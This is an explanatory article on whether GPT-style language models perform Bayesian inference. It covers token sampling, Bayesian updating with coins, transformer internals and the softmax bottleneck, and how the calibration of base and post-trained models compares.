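# Is GPT a Bayesian next-word predictor? Output distribution, sampling and Bayesian inference in language models

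## What does it mean to call GPT a Bayesian next-word predictor?

GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is a family of language models from OpenAI. People also use the name loosely for similar models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. ChatGPT and its rivals use such a model to produce answers one word at a time, which is why "next-word predictor" is their usual short description. Some researchers add "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Adding "Bayesian" makes the description a much stronger claim, because it proposes a theory of how the models use the text they are given.

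### The generation loop

Strictly, the models predict tokens. A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, and it can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while other languages break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The text that a user supplies is called the prompt.

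Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the prompt "So long and thanks for". The network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and in their simplified picture "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and a function called softmax ensures that they are positive and add to one. A procedure outside the network, the sampler, then picks a token. The simplest sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "all" if the number falls below 0.44, "the" if it falls between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. Many samplers reshape the distribution first, for instance with a setting called temperature.

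Suppose the sampler picks "all". The system appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". The network outputs a new distribution, with probability 0.77 on "the" and 0.17 on "your". This process repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit. Only the text changes between rounds, while the network's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Software usually stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.

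A system that generates one token at a time can still produce text with an overall structure. Benzon (2023), in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, argued this on the forum LessWrong because the stories he got from ChatGPT followed a regular plot from opening to celebration. One reply pointed to the chain rule of probability. The probability that the example continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and longer continuations need only more factors. Drawing one token at a time from these distributions is therefore the same as drawing a complete continuation from the distribution over all continuations, so the first word of a story can still fit its last.

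Benzon also complained that popular accounts blur training with use. In the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next in existing text. Developers then train this base model further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers to turn it into an assistant (post-training). "Next-token prediction" describes the goal of the first stage and the form of the output at every stage, but not what the network computes between prompt and output.

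### Two meanings of "inference"

Engineers call running a trained model "inference". Jurafsky and Martin use the word this way for prompting a model to generate text, and so does Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, which adds that the word has a somewhat different meaning in statistics. In statistics, inference means drawing conclusions about something unobserved from data, and Bayesian inference is one method of doing so. The two uses are unrelated, so a model could run inference in the engineering sense without performing any in the statistical sense.

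### A coin of unknown bias

The statistician's sense is easiest to see with a coin. Suppose a coin has either a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and we start by giving each possibility a probability of one half. Those starting probabilities are the prior. The coin's bias is a latent source, meaning the unobserved thing that generates the observations. The latent source of a text might be its author or its topic.

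The coin lands heads, heads, tails. How probable were those tosses under each bias? Under 0.8 the answer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and under 0.2 it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add to one:

P(bias 0.8 | heads, heads, tails) = (0.5 × 0.128) / (0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.032) = 0.8

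This is the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin, and the other coin's is 0.2. The posterior equals the bias here only by coincidence. To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian averages the two coins' chances of heads, weighting each by its coin's posterior probability. The result, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, is the posterior predictive probability of heads. Someone who considered only the likelier coin would forecast 0.8, which is too confident because there is still a one in five chance that the coin favours tails.

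A different prior gives a different forecast from the same tosses. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. After heads, heads, tails, it gives 3/5, or 0.6. The raw frequency of heads, which uses no prior, is 2/3.

| Tosses so far | Posterior for bias 0.8 | Chance of heads next, bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Chance of heads next, uniform prior | Raw frequency of heads |
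|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |
| heads | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.667 | 1 |
| heads, heads | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.75 | 1 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.667 |

The posterior in each row serves as the prior for the next toss, and updating toss by toss gives the same result as updating on all three at once. After a long run of heads, the two forecasts would differ more. The uniform-prior forecast would approach 1, while the forecast for the two-bias coin could never pass 0.8, because no coin in that prior lands heads more often than that. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT, on coins from these same two priors, so researchers can check a real network's predictions against numbers like those in the middle columns.

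A single forecast gives little information about the posterior behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares the uniform-prior observer with one who has been told the probability of heads and treats it as fixed. If the stated probability is 0.6 and the first observer has seen two heads in three tosses, both forecast 0.6. After three more heads, the first observer has seen five heads in six tosses and moves to 6/8, or 0.75, while the second stays at 0.6, as they would after any other result. Finding out whether a predictor is Bayesian, and with what prior, therefore requires giving it more data and measuring how far its forecast changes.

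### Six things the claim may mean

By 2024 the idea that language models do something of this kind was common enough that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, could speak of numerous works that had proposed it. Their subject was in-context learning, the improvement of a model's predictions from data in the prompt while its weights stay unchanged. But "GPT is Bayesian" can mean at least six things:

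1. **It outputs probabilities.** For any prompt, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a number, and the numbers add to one.
2. **It conditions on the prompt.** A different prompt leads to different probabilities.
3. **It holds a posterior over its own weights.** Training would leave behind a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and each prediction would average over those settings.
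4. **Its predictions match a posterior predictive over latent sources.** The next-token distribution would equal the result of a Bayesian calculation that starts from some prior over coins, topics or authors and takes the prompt as its evidence.
5. **It carries out the updating internally.** Some quantities inside the network would play the parts of prior, likelihood and posterior, and the prediction would depend on them.
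6. **The probabilities it states or implies are coherent.** The numbers that a model writes in its answers, or that its token probabilities imply, would fit together under the laws of probability.

### Word-pair counts: probabilities without Bayes

A very simple model can output probabilities and condition on the prompt (claims 1 and 2). Jurafsky and Martin introduce language models with a table of word-pair counts from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system from the last century that answered questions about restaurants. The corpus has 9,332 sentences and 1,446 different words. Each row below is for one word, and the columns show how often certain words came directly after it.

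| First word | then "want" | then "to" | then "eat" | then "food" | then "lunch" | Occurrences of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2,533 |
| want | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 927 |
| eat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 746 |
| chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 1 | 158 |

Dividing each count by the number of times the first word occurs gives a probability. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. After "chinese", the probability of "to" is 0 and that of "food" is 0.52. Each row adds to one when all 1,446 columns are included, plus one for the end of a sentence. The table thus outputs probabilities that depend on the previous word. It can also generate text with the same loop as GPT, by picking a word from the row, moving to that word's row and picking again. The chain rule then gives probabilities for whole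 sentences, such as 0.000031 for "i want english food".

The probabilities in this table are relative frequencies, calculated the same way as the 0.667 for the coin. Statisticians call them maximum-likelihood estimates because they are the values that make the corpus most probable. The calculation uses no prior, so the table is not Bayesian, and a context longer than one word would not change that. The infini-gram project, which Jurafsky and Martin also describe, computes the same kind of frequencies for contexts of any length by counting over a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. Those probabilities also depend on the prompt, so dependence on the prompt is not enough to make GPT Bayesian.

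"Want" never follows "want" in the corpus, so the table gives the pair zero probability, which is too strong a conclusion from 927 cases. An old remedy is to add one to every count, which introduces a prior. The probability of "to" after "want" then falls from 0.66 to (608 + 1)/(927 + 1,446), or about 0.26, which shows how much a poor prior can distort an estimate when data are scarce. This is Laplace's coin formula with 1,446 possible outcomes instead of two, and it gives the exact posterior predictive probability if every possible row of probabilities is equally likely beforehand. The unknown quantity is the table's own contents and the evidence is the training corpus, so the smoothed table is a small example of claim 3, a posterior over the model's own parameters.

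### Learning from the prompt

Neither version of the table can learn from the prompt. A user could type "want food" fifty times in a row, and the probability of "food" after the next "want" would not change. Claim 4 is an attempt to explain in-context learning, the ability the table lacks. On this account, the repeated phrase would be evidence about the latent source of this particular text, as three tosses are evidence about a particular coin. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* summarises the usual argument before criticising it: training text is best explained as a mixture of many sources, so the best possible next-token predictor would in effect infer which source the text came from. But no one gives GPT a list of sources or a prior over them, so *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) asks whether a model trained without an explicit latent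 variable can still have an implicit one, with a corresponding prior and likelihood.

A model could match the Bayesian forecast (claim 4) without carrying out the updating internally (claim 5), as the coin example shows. Feder and Urbanke write the Bayesian forecast as a ratio of two probabilities for whole sequences. Averaged over the two biases, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.08, and the same sequence with another head at the end has probability 0.0544. The ratio is 0.68, the same forecast as before, but the calculation never produces a posterior for either coin. A printed list of forecasts, one for each count of heads and tails, would also give the right answer. Correct forecasts are compatible with several internal workings, so a finding about one claim can't be assumed to hold for the other. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) goes further and argues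 that correct posterior prediction does not by itself establish that a system believes anything.

### Coherence

Coherence (claim 6) concerns whether several probabilities are consistent with each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain it with bets in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Suppose exactly one of two events must happen, and someone gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. On the usual reading, that person should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the first event happens, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. Buying both costs 1.10 and returns exactly 1, so the buyer loses 0.10 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. It is possible only when the probabilities break a basic law of probability, in this case that they must add to one.

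We can get the numbers from a language model by asking it to write them out or by reading them off the probabilities of the answer tokens. Filbry and colleagues also distinguish between asking questions in a single chat and asking them in separate chats. Consistency across separate chats is the harder test because the first answer is not in the prompt, so the model cannot adjust its second answer to match.

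Coherent probabilities can still be bad forecasts. If a weather service announced a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain every day in the Sahara, its forecasts would be coherent, and no one could make a Dutch book against it. But the forecasts would be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities would not match how often it rained.

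## How does a transformer turn a prompt into next-token probabilities?

GPT models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a network in which the calculation at one position in a text can draw on other positions through an operation called attention. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

This section uses the example prompt "The weather today was cold and" and the network gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 21 billion weights that anyone can download. Its dimensions come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

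### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka shows "The capital of Germany is" becoming 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model outputs 19846, which the tokenizer turns back into "Berlin". The numbers are only labels, and each family of models has its own vocabulary. The vocabulary for gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 entries. Suppose each of the six words in the weather prompt is one token.

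The network looks up each token number in an embedding table, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The model learned these values during training, along with its other weights. The prompt is now six vectors of 2,880 numbers each. This length, called the model's width, stays the same through all 24 layers. The lookup ignores context, so "cold" starts with the same vector in a weather report as in a history of the Cold War.

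### Attention

The vector for "and" starts with no information about the weather. To add some, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at "and" with the key at each position so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Each dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, is a score for how much that position should contribute.

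Suppose the scores at "and" are 3 for "cold", 2 for "weather" and 0 for each of the other four words, including "and" itself. Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving about 20.1, 7.4 and four ones, and divides each by their total, 31.5. The weights are 0.64 for "cold", 0.23 for "weather" and 0.03 for each of the rest. The network multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds the products, so the result at "and" consists mostly of information from "cold".

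A rule called the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so "weather" receives nothing from "cold". The mask is necessary because the network makes a prediction at every position of a text at once during training, and could otherwise copy each answer from the next position. The mask also keeps the earlier vectors unchanged when a word is added at the end, so software can store their keys and values and reuse them in the next round.

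A weighted sum does not depend on word order, so shuffling the first five words would not change the first layer's result at "and". To make order matter, gpt-oss-20b rotates each query and key through angles that depend on its position. The dot product then depends on the distance between two words as well as on their content.

Each layer does this in 64 parallel attention heads, with queries of length 64. Groups of eight heads share their keys and values, which saves memory. Another matrix combines the 64 results into one vector of length 2,880. Attention covers only the most recent 128 tokens in every second layer and up to 131,072 in the others.

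### Feed-forward layers and the running sum

Attention moves information between positions, while the second half of each layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. In its basic form, the block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. gpt-oss-20b has 32 such sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. For each token, a small router scores the experts and selects the four with the highest scores. The experts contain 19.1 billion of the model's 20.9 billion weights, but the model uses only 3.6 billion weights for each token, including those outside the experts.

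Each of the two blocks adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so after 24 layers the vector at "and" is the original embedding plus 48 block outputs. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Before each block, the network rescales the block's input to a standard size.

After the last layer, the network normalises the vector once more by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. The result at the last position is h, a vector of 2,880 numbers. Anything the earlier layers computed about the weather, the grammar or the likely author can affect the next-token distribution only through h.

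### From h to logits

The last matrix, the unembedding matrix W, has one row of 2,880 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by h gives the logits:

z = Wh

Each logit is the dot product of h with one token's row, so a token gets a high logit when its row points in a similar direction to h and a low one when its row points the opposite way.

| Object | Size in gpt-oss-20b for a six-token prompt |
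|---|---|
| Token numbers | 6 |
| Embedding table | 201,088 × 2,880 |
| Running vectors | 6 × 2,880 |
| Queries, per position and layer | 64 × 64 |
| Keys, per position and layer | 8 × 64 |
| Values, per position and layer | 8 × 64 |
| Final vector h | 2,880 |
| Unembedding matrix W | 201,088 × 2,880 |
| Logits z | 201,088 |

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

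p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

The numerator is the exponential of one token's logit, and the denominator adds up the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. To see the arithmetic, imagine a model with only five tokens to choose from after "The weather today was cold and", with these invented logits:

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.472 |
| wet | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.287 |
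| windy | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.174 |
| sunny | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.064 |
| sugary | -3.0 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Total | | 15.639 | 1 |

**Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.** If we add 10 to all five logits, each exponential and the total grow by the same factor, about 22,026, which cancels. A single logit therefore has no meaning by itself, and nobody can recover the original logits from the probabilities alone. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) avoids this problem by using centred logits, which are the logits minus their average. In the example the average is 0.3, so the centred logits are 1.7, 1.2, 0.7, -0.3 and -3.3. Taking the logarithms of the five probabilities and subtracting the average logarithm from each gives the same numbers.

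**A difference between two logits is a log-odds.** The logit of "grey" is 0.5 higher than that of "wet", so "grey" is exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as probable. It is 5 higher than that of "sugary", so "grey" is 148 times as probable as "sugary". Other tokens' logits don't affect these ratios. If the logit of "windy" rose to 3, the probability of "grey" would fall to 0.224 and that of "wet" to 0.136, but "grey" would still be 1.65 times as probable as "wet".

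**No token gets a probability of exactly zero**, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Even "sugary" keeps a small chance, though a computer may round an extremely small probability to zero. Softmax therefore avoids the zero probability that the table of word-pair counts gave "want want", but it also can't exclude nonsense. If 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 201,088 were unsuitable and each had a probability of one in ten million, the chance of sampling one of them would be 2% at every step.

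### Two uses of softmax

A transformer uses softmax in attention to weight positions in the existing text, and again at the output to assign probabilities to tokens in the vocabulary. The weight of 0.64 on "cold" in the attention example is how much that word's vector contributes to a weighted sum, not the probability that "cold" comes next.

In gpt-oss-20b, a head's attention weights can add up to less than one. Each head has a learned bias that adds a term to the denominator of its softmax, so the head can take almost nothing from any position. If that term were 20.1 in the example, the weight on "cold" would fall to 0.39 and the six weights would add up to 0.61.

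*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) deliberately connects the two uses by adding a second output to the network that weights earlier positions much as attention does. This output adds up the weights of all the positions that hold the same token and treats the total as the probability that this token comes next. The model then mixes these probabilities with those from the ordinary softmax. In this design, a weight of 0.64 on "cold" would raise the chance of another "cold". The idea suits ordinary text because about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus also appear in the preceding few thousand tokens. With the extra output, models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the final loss of standard models 1.25 to 2 times as fast.

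### The softmax bottleneck

The logits for 201,088 tokens all come from the 2,880 numbers in h, so they can't all vary independently. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the five-token model had a width of 1, so that h and each token's row in W were single numbers. If the rows were 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.0 and -3.0, then h = 1 would give the probabilities in the table above. A larger h would make "grey" more probable, h = 0 would make all five tokens equally likely, and a negative h would make "sugary" the most probable token. But no value of h, and therefore no prompt, could make "wet" the most probable.

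The general limit is on the rank of a matrix, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. Suppose a matrix holds the logits for every possible prompt, with one row per prompt. Each row is the product of some h with the same W, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the width d. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts one number from every logit in a row, so the matrix of log-probabilities has a rank of at most d + 1, which is 2,881 for gpt-oss-20b. If the true log-probabilities of language have a higher rank, the model must get some of them wrong, however good its other layers are.

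Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and argued that language has a high rank. For example, "North" often comes before "Korea" in international news but seldom in a textbook on American domestic history. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could produce all such differences, but they could not prove it because nobody knows the true distribution of language.

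To escape the rank limit, they computed several softmax distributions for each prompt and averaged the probabilities. Averaging the logits would have left the limit in place. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test, this reduced the perplexity of a recurrent network (an older design) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and lower is better. The weights in the average are not priors in the Bayesian sense, although they are sometimes called priors, because the network computes them from the prompt.

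Later work suggests that the limit on what a model can express matters less than Yang and colleagues feared, at least for wide models. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several trained models and fitted new output matrices of restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The recurrent networks of 2017 were below this threshold, at only a few hundred numbers wide, while gpt-oss-20b is well above it.

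The probabilities of the most likely tokens are the easiest to get right. With a width of just 2, we could place the tokens' rows around a circle. Pointing h at any row would then make that token the most probable, and lengthening h would raise its probability as far as needed. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Errors forced by the width can therefore fall on the many improbable tokens, which have little effect on a forecast.

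*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the rank hypothesis on real text. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training corpus of the Pythia models, a family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each string. Izzo then fitted a free vector of 2,560 numbers to each string and each token, with softmax as the only other constraint. The fit came much closer to the counts than even the largest Pythia model did, so the bottleneck can't explain most of the models' errors on these strings. The result might not hold for many more strings, since the models made about 300 billion predictions during training.

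A narrow output can still impair training. Each prediction produces an error signal with one number per token in the vocabulary, which must pass back through W to reach the earlier layers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that 95–99% of the signal's size disappears at this step in five families of models. The paper also compares eight models that have the same layers but output matrices limited to different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The least restricted model needed a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss of the most restricted one. Another test used an invented language in which every text repeats a single token. A transformer of width 576 could in principle represent this language perfectly, but it failed to learn the rule when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens.

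The bottleneck also leaves a detectable pattern in the outputs. Since the final normalisation gives every vector the same length, the vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs from four open models, including a gpt-oss model, and measured each output's distance from each model's ellipse. Each output was closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced it.

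None of this is a serious obstacle for a test with coins. The only two tokens are heads and tails, and their probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits, so even a width of 1 is enough to express any forecast.

### No random draw and no explicit Bayes' rule

The network computes the probabilities from the token numbers using fixed arithmetic, so the same weights and prompt give the same distribution each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. In the five-token example, it assigns a probability of 0.472 to "grey" and 0.287 to "wet". The sampler then draws a token at random from this distribution.

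No step explicitly applies Bayes' rule, since the program contains no instruction to multiply a prior by a likelihood. Softmax resembles the final step of Bayes' rule because both rescale positive numbers so that they add to one. For the coin that landed heads, heads, tails, prior times likelihood was 0.064 for the 0.8 bias and 0.016 for the 0.2 bias. If we feed the logarithms of those two numbers to softmax, it returns the posterior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, but only because the scores we chose already contained the prior and the likelihood. Training could in principle produce weights that compute such scores, though the design of the network does not guarantee it. Researchers have looked for posteriors in the internal vectors of small transformers.

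Softmax turns any scores into a probability distribution. If we swapped the logits of "grey" and "sugary", "sugary" would get a probability of 0.472, and the five probabilities would still add to one. A network with random weights also produces a complete next-token distribution for every prompt, but only training can make those probabilities useful as forecasts.

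## What are these probabilities of?

The softmax output gets its meaning from the log loss used in training. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the weather example, "grey" had a probability of 0.472, so the loss is 0.75 if the text continues with "grey" and 5.75 if it continues with "sugary". The first stage of training is meant to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

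### The forecast with the lowest loss

Suppose a certain prompt occurs many times in the training text, and "grey" follows it 70% of the time and "wet" 30%. If a model gives "grey" a probability of q and "wet" the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = -0.7 ln q - 0.3 ln(1 - q)

| Probability of "grey" | Loss if "grey" follows | Loss if "wet" follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
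| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The slope of L is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 - q), which gives q = 0.7. With a full vocabulary, the average loss is also lowest when each token's predicted probability equals its frequency after that prompt. If the text comes from many authors, that frequency is an average over them.

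The best forecast still has a loss of 0.611, because the text itself varies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) allows for this. To predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, OpenAI fitted a curve with a constant term for the loss that no amount of computing removes. The excess over the minimum, such as 0.154 at q = 0.9, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true frequencies and the forecast:

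D(p, q) = sum_x p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A different score would have a different optimum. If a model were scored only on how many of its guesses were correct, it would do best by giving "grey" a probability of 1.

### What training leaves unfinished

Training returns one set of weights that fits well and does not average over other settings that would fit about as well. It also does not reach the minimum loss for every prompt. Most long prompts occur once in the corpus or never, so the model has no frequency to copy and must generalise from similar text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching the distribution of language exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

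A model may also be unable to express the right answer. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time on a mix of "she" and "he" prompts. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model in small steps meant to reduce the loss, and stops when the budget runs out.

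Calibration is much easier to achieve than the best possible forecasts. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on a large group of two-choice questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60% throughout the group would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that training finds any improvement the network could easily learn. A model can therefore become calibrated while its individual forecasts are still far from optimal.

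### A likely continuation and a true statement

These probabilities describe which token is likely to come next in text. A user who asks for the capital of France wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, which is a different probability.

The same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might begin with "Paris" or with "The capital is Paris", so the probability that the first token is "Paris" measures only part of its support for that answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that the most probable string may therefore not express the most probable answer. If a model gives "television" 0.40, "computer" 0.35 and "PC" 0.25, "television" is the most probable string, but "computer" and "PC" mean the same thing and together have 0.60. In principle, the solution is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. *Increasing Probability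 Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) showed that splitting probability among different wordings can't change which listed option wins if the total probability of strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

Adding up the probabilities of synonyms does not help when people write false things. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions that test for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely under the training distribution. A better fit to the corpus should make such errors more common. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with post-training.

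True statements can mislead too, because writers leave out what is obvious. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. The paper also uses a coin to distinguish three distributions. The first is how often texts report heads, which may be more often than the coin lands heads. The second is what a good guesser would answer, which is heads every time if the coin favours heads at all. The third is the coin's actual chance of heads. Pre-training fits the model to the first, and the three coincide only in special cases.

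A language model's output probabilities may not match the chances given in the prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports this mismatch for prompts that imply a probability. For example, a prompt might describe 98 red and 99 blue objects, which makes the chance of red 98/197, or 0.497. The test added up the probabilities of variants such as "red" and "Red", so capitalisation can't explain the mismatch.

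### How well calibrated are base models?

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave base models of 800 million to 52 billion weights a wide range of these questions and recorded the probability of each letter. They calculated the expected calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins by probability, finding the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that were right, and averaging the gaps. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

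Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to open questions. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used each group's share of the answers to estimate its probability. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. But when base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident on the mathematics questions. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up less than half of the 50 answers.

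Their explanation is that training can correct a model's confidence only if the network can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but usually not when asked to do a long calculation. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that earlier evidence covers only short answers, and then examines long scientific ones.

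### Why calibrated models still make things up

A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. The best forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. A date sampled from this forecast is wrong about 364 times out of 365, yet the sentence reads as smoothly as one about Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. They asked three times and got three different wrong dates.

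They also estimate how often this must happen. The argument uses an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much is still missing from it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, the theorem is

error rate ≥ s - 2/E - (35 + 6 ln N)/√N - δ

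with at least 99% probability. Here s is the share that appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers per question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.18 - δ. A model can therefore make far fewer errors of this kind only by being less calibrated.

A simple program that looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would make no such errors, but it would forecast human text poorly, because few people write that reply. The theorem thus applies to models that imitate the corpus, and it does not show that errors are inevitable for every system.

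Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### How post-training changes the target

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the log loss but replaces the corpus with example answers. The model then predicts what an approved answer would contain. Reinforcement learning replaces the log loss with a reward function, which scores complete answers generated by the model, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of a mathematical result. After this stage, the probabilities are no longer meant to match the frequencies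 in any body of text.

Wagner and Abend illustrate the change with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". When a model continues the phrase, the probability of "are" should match how often "are" comes next in text. But if a user asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is always "are", so its probability should be close to 1.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model's were much further off. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six open models. It also tested the post-trained models without the chat format, to see whether the format alone was responsible for the difference.

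| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain prompt | Calibration error, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
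| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the average error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it to 0.22, so most of the increase came from post-training. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

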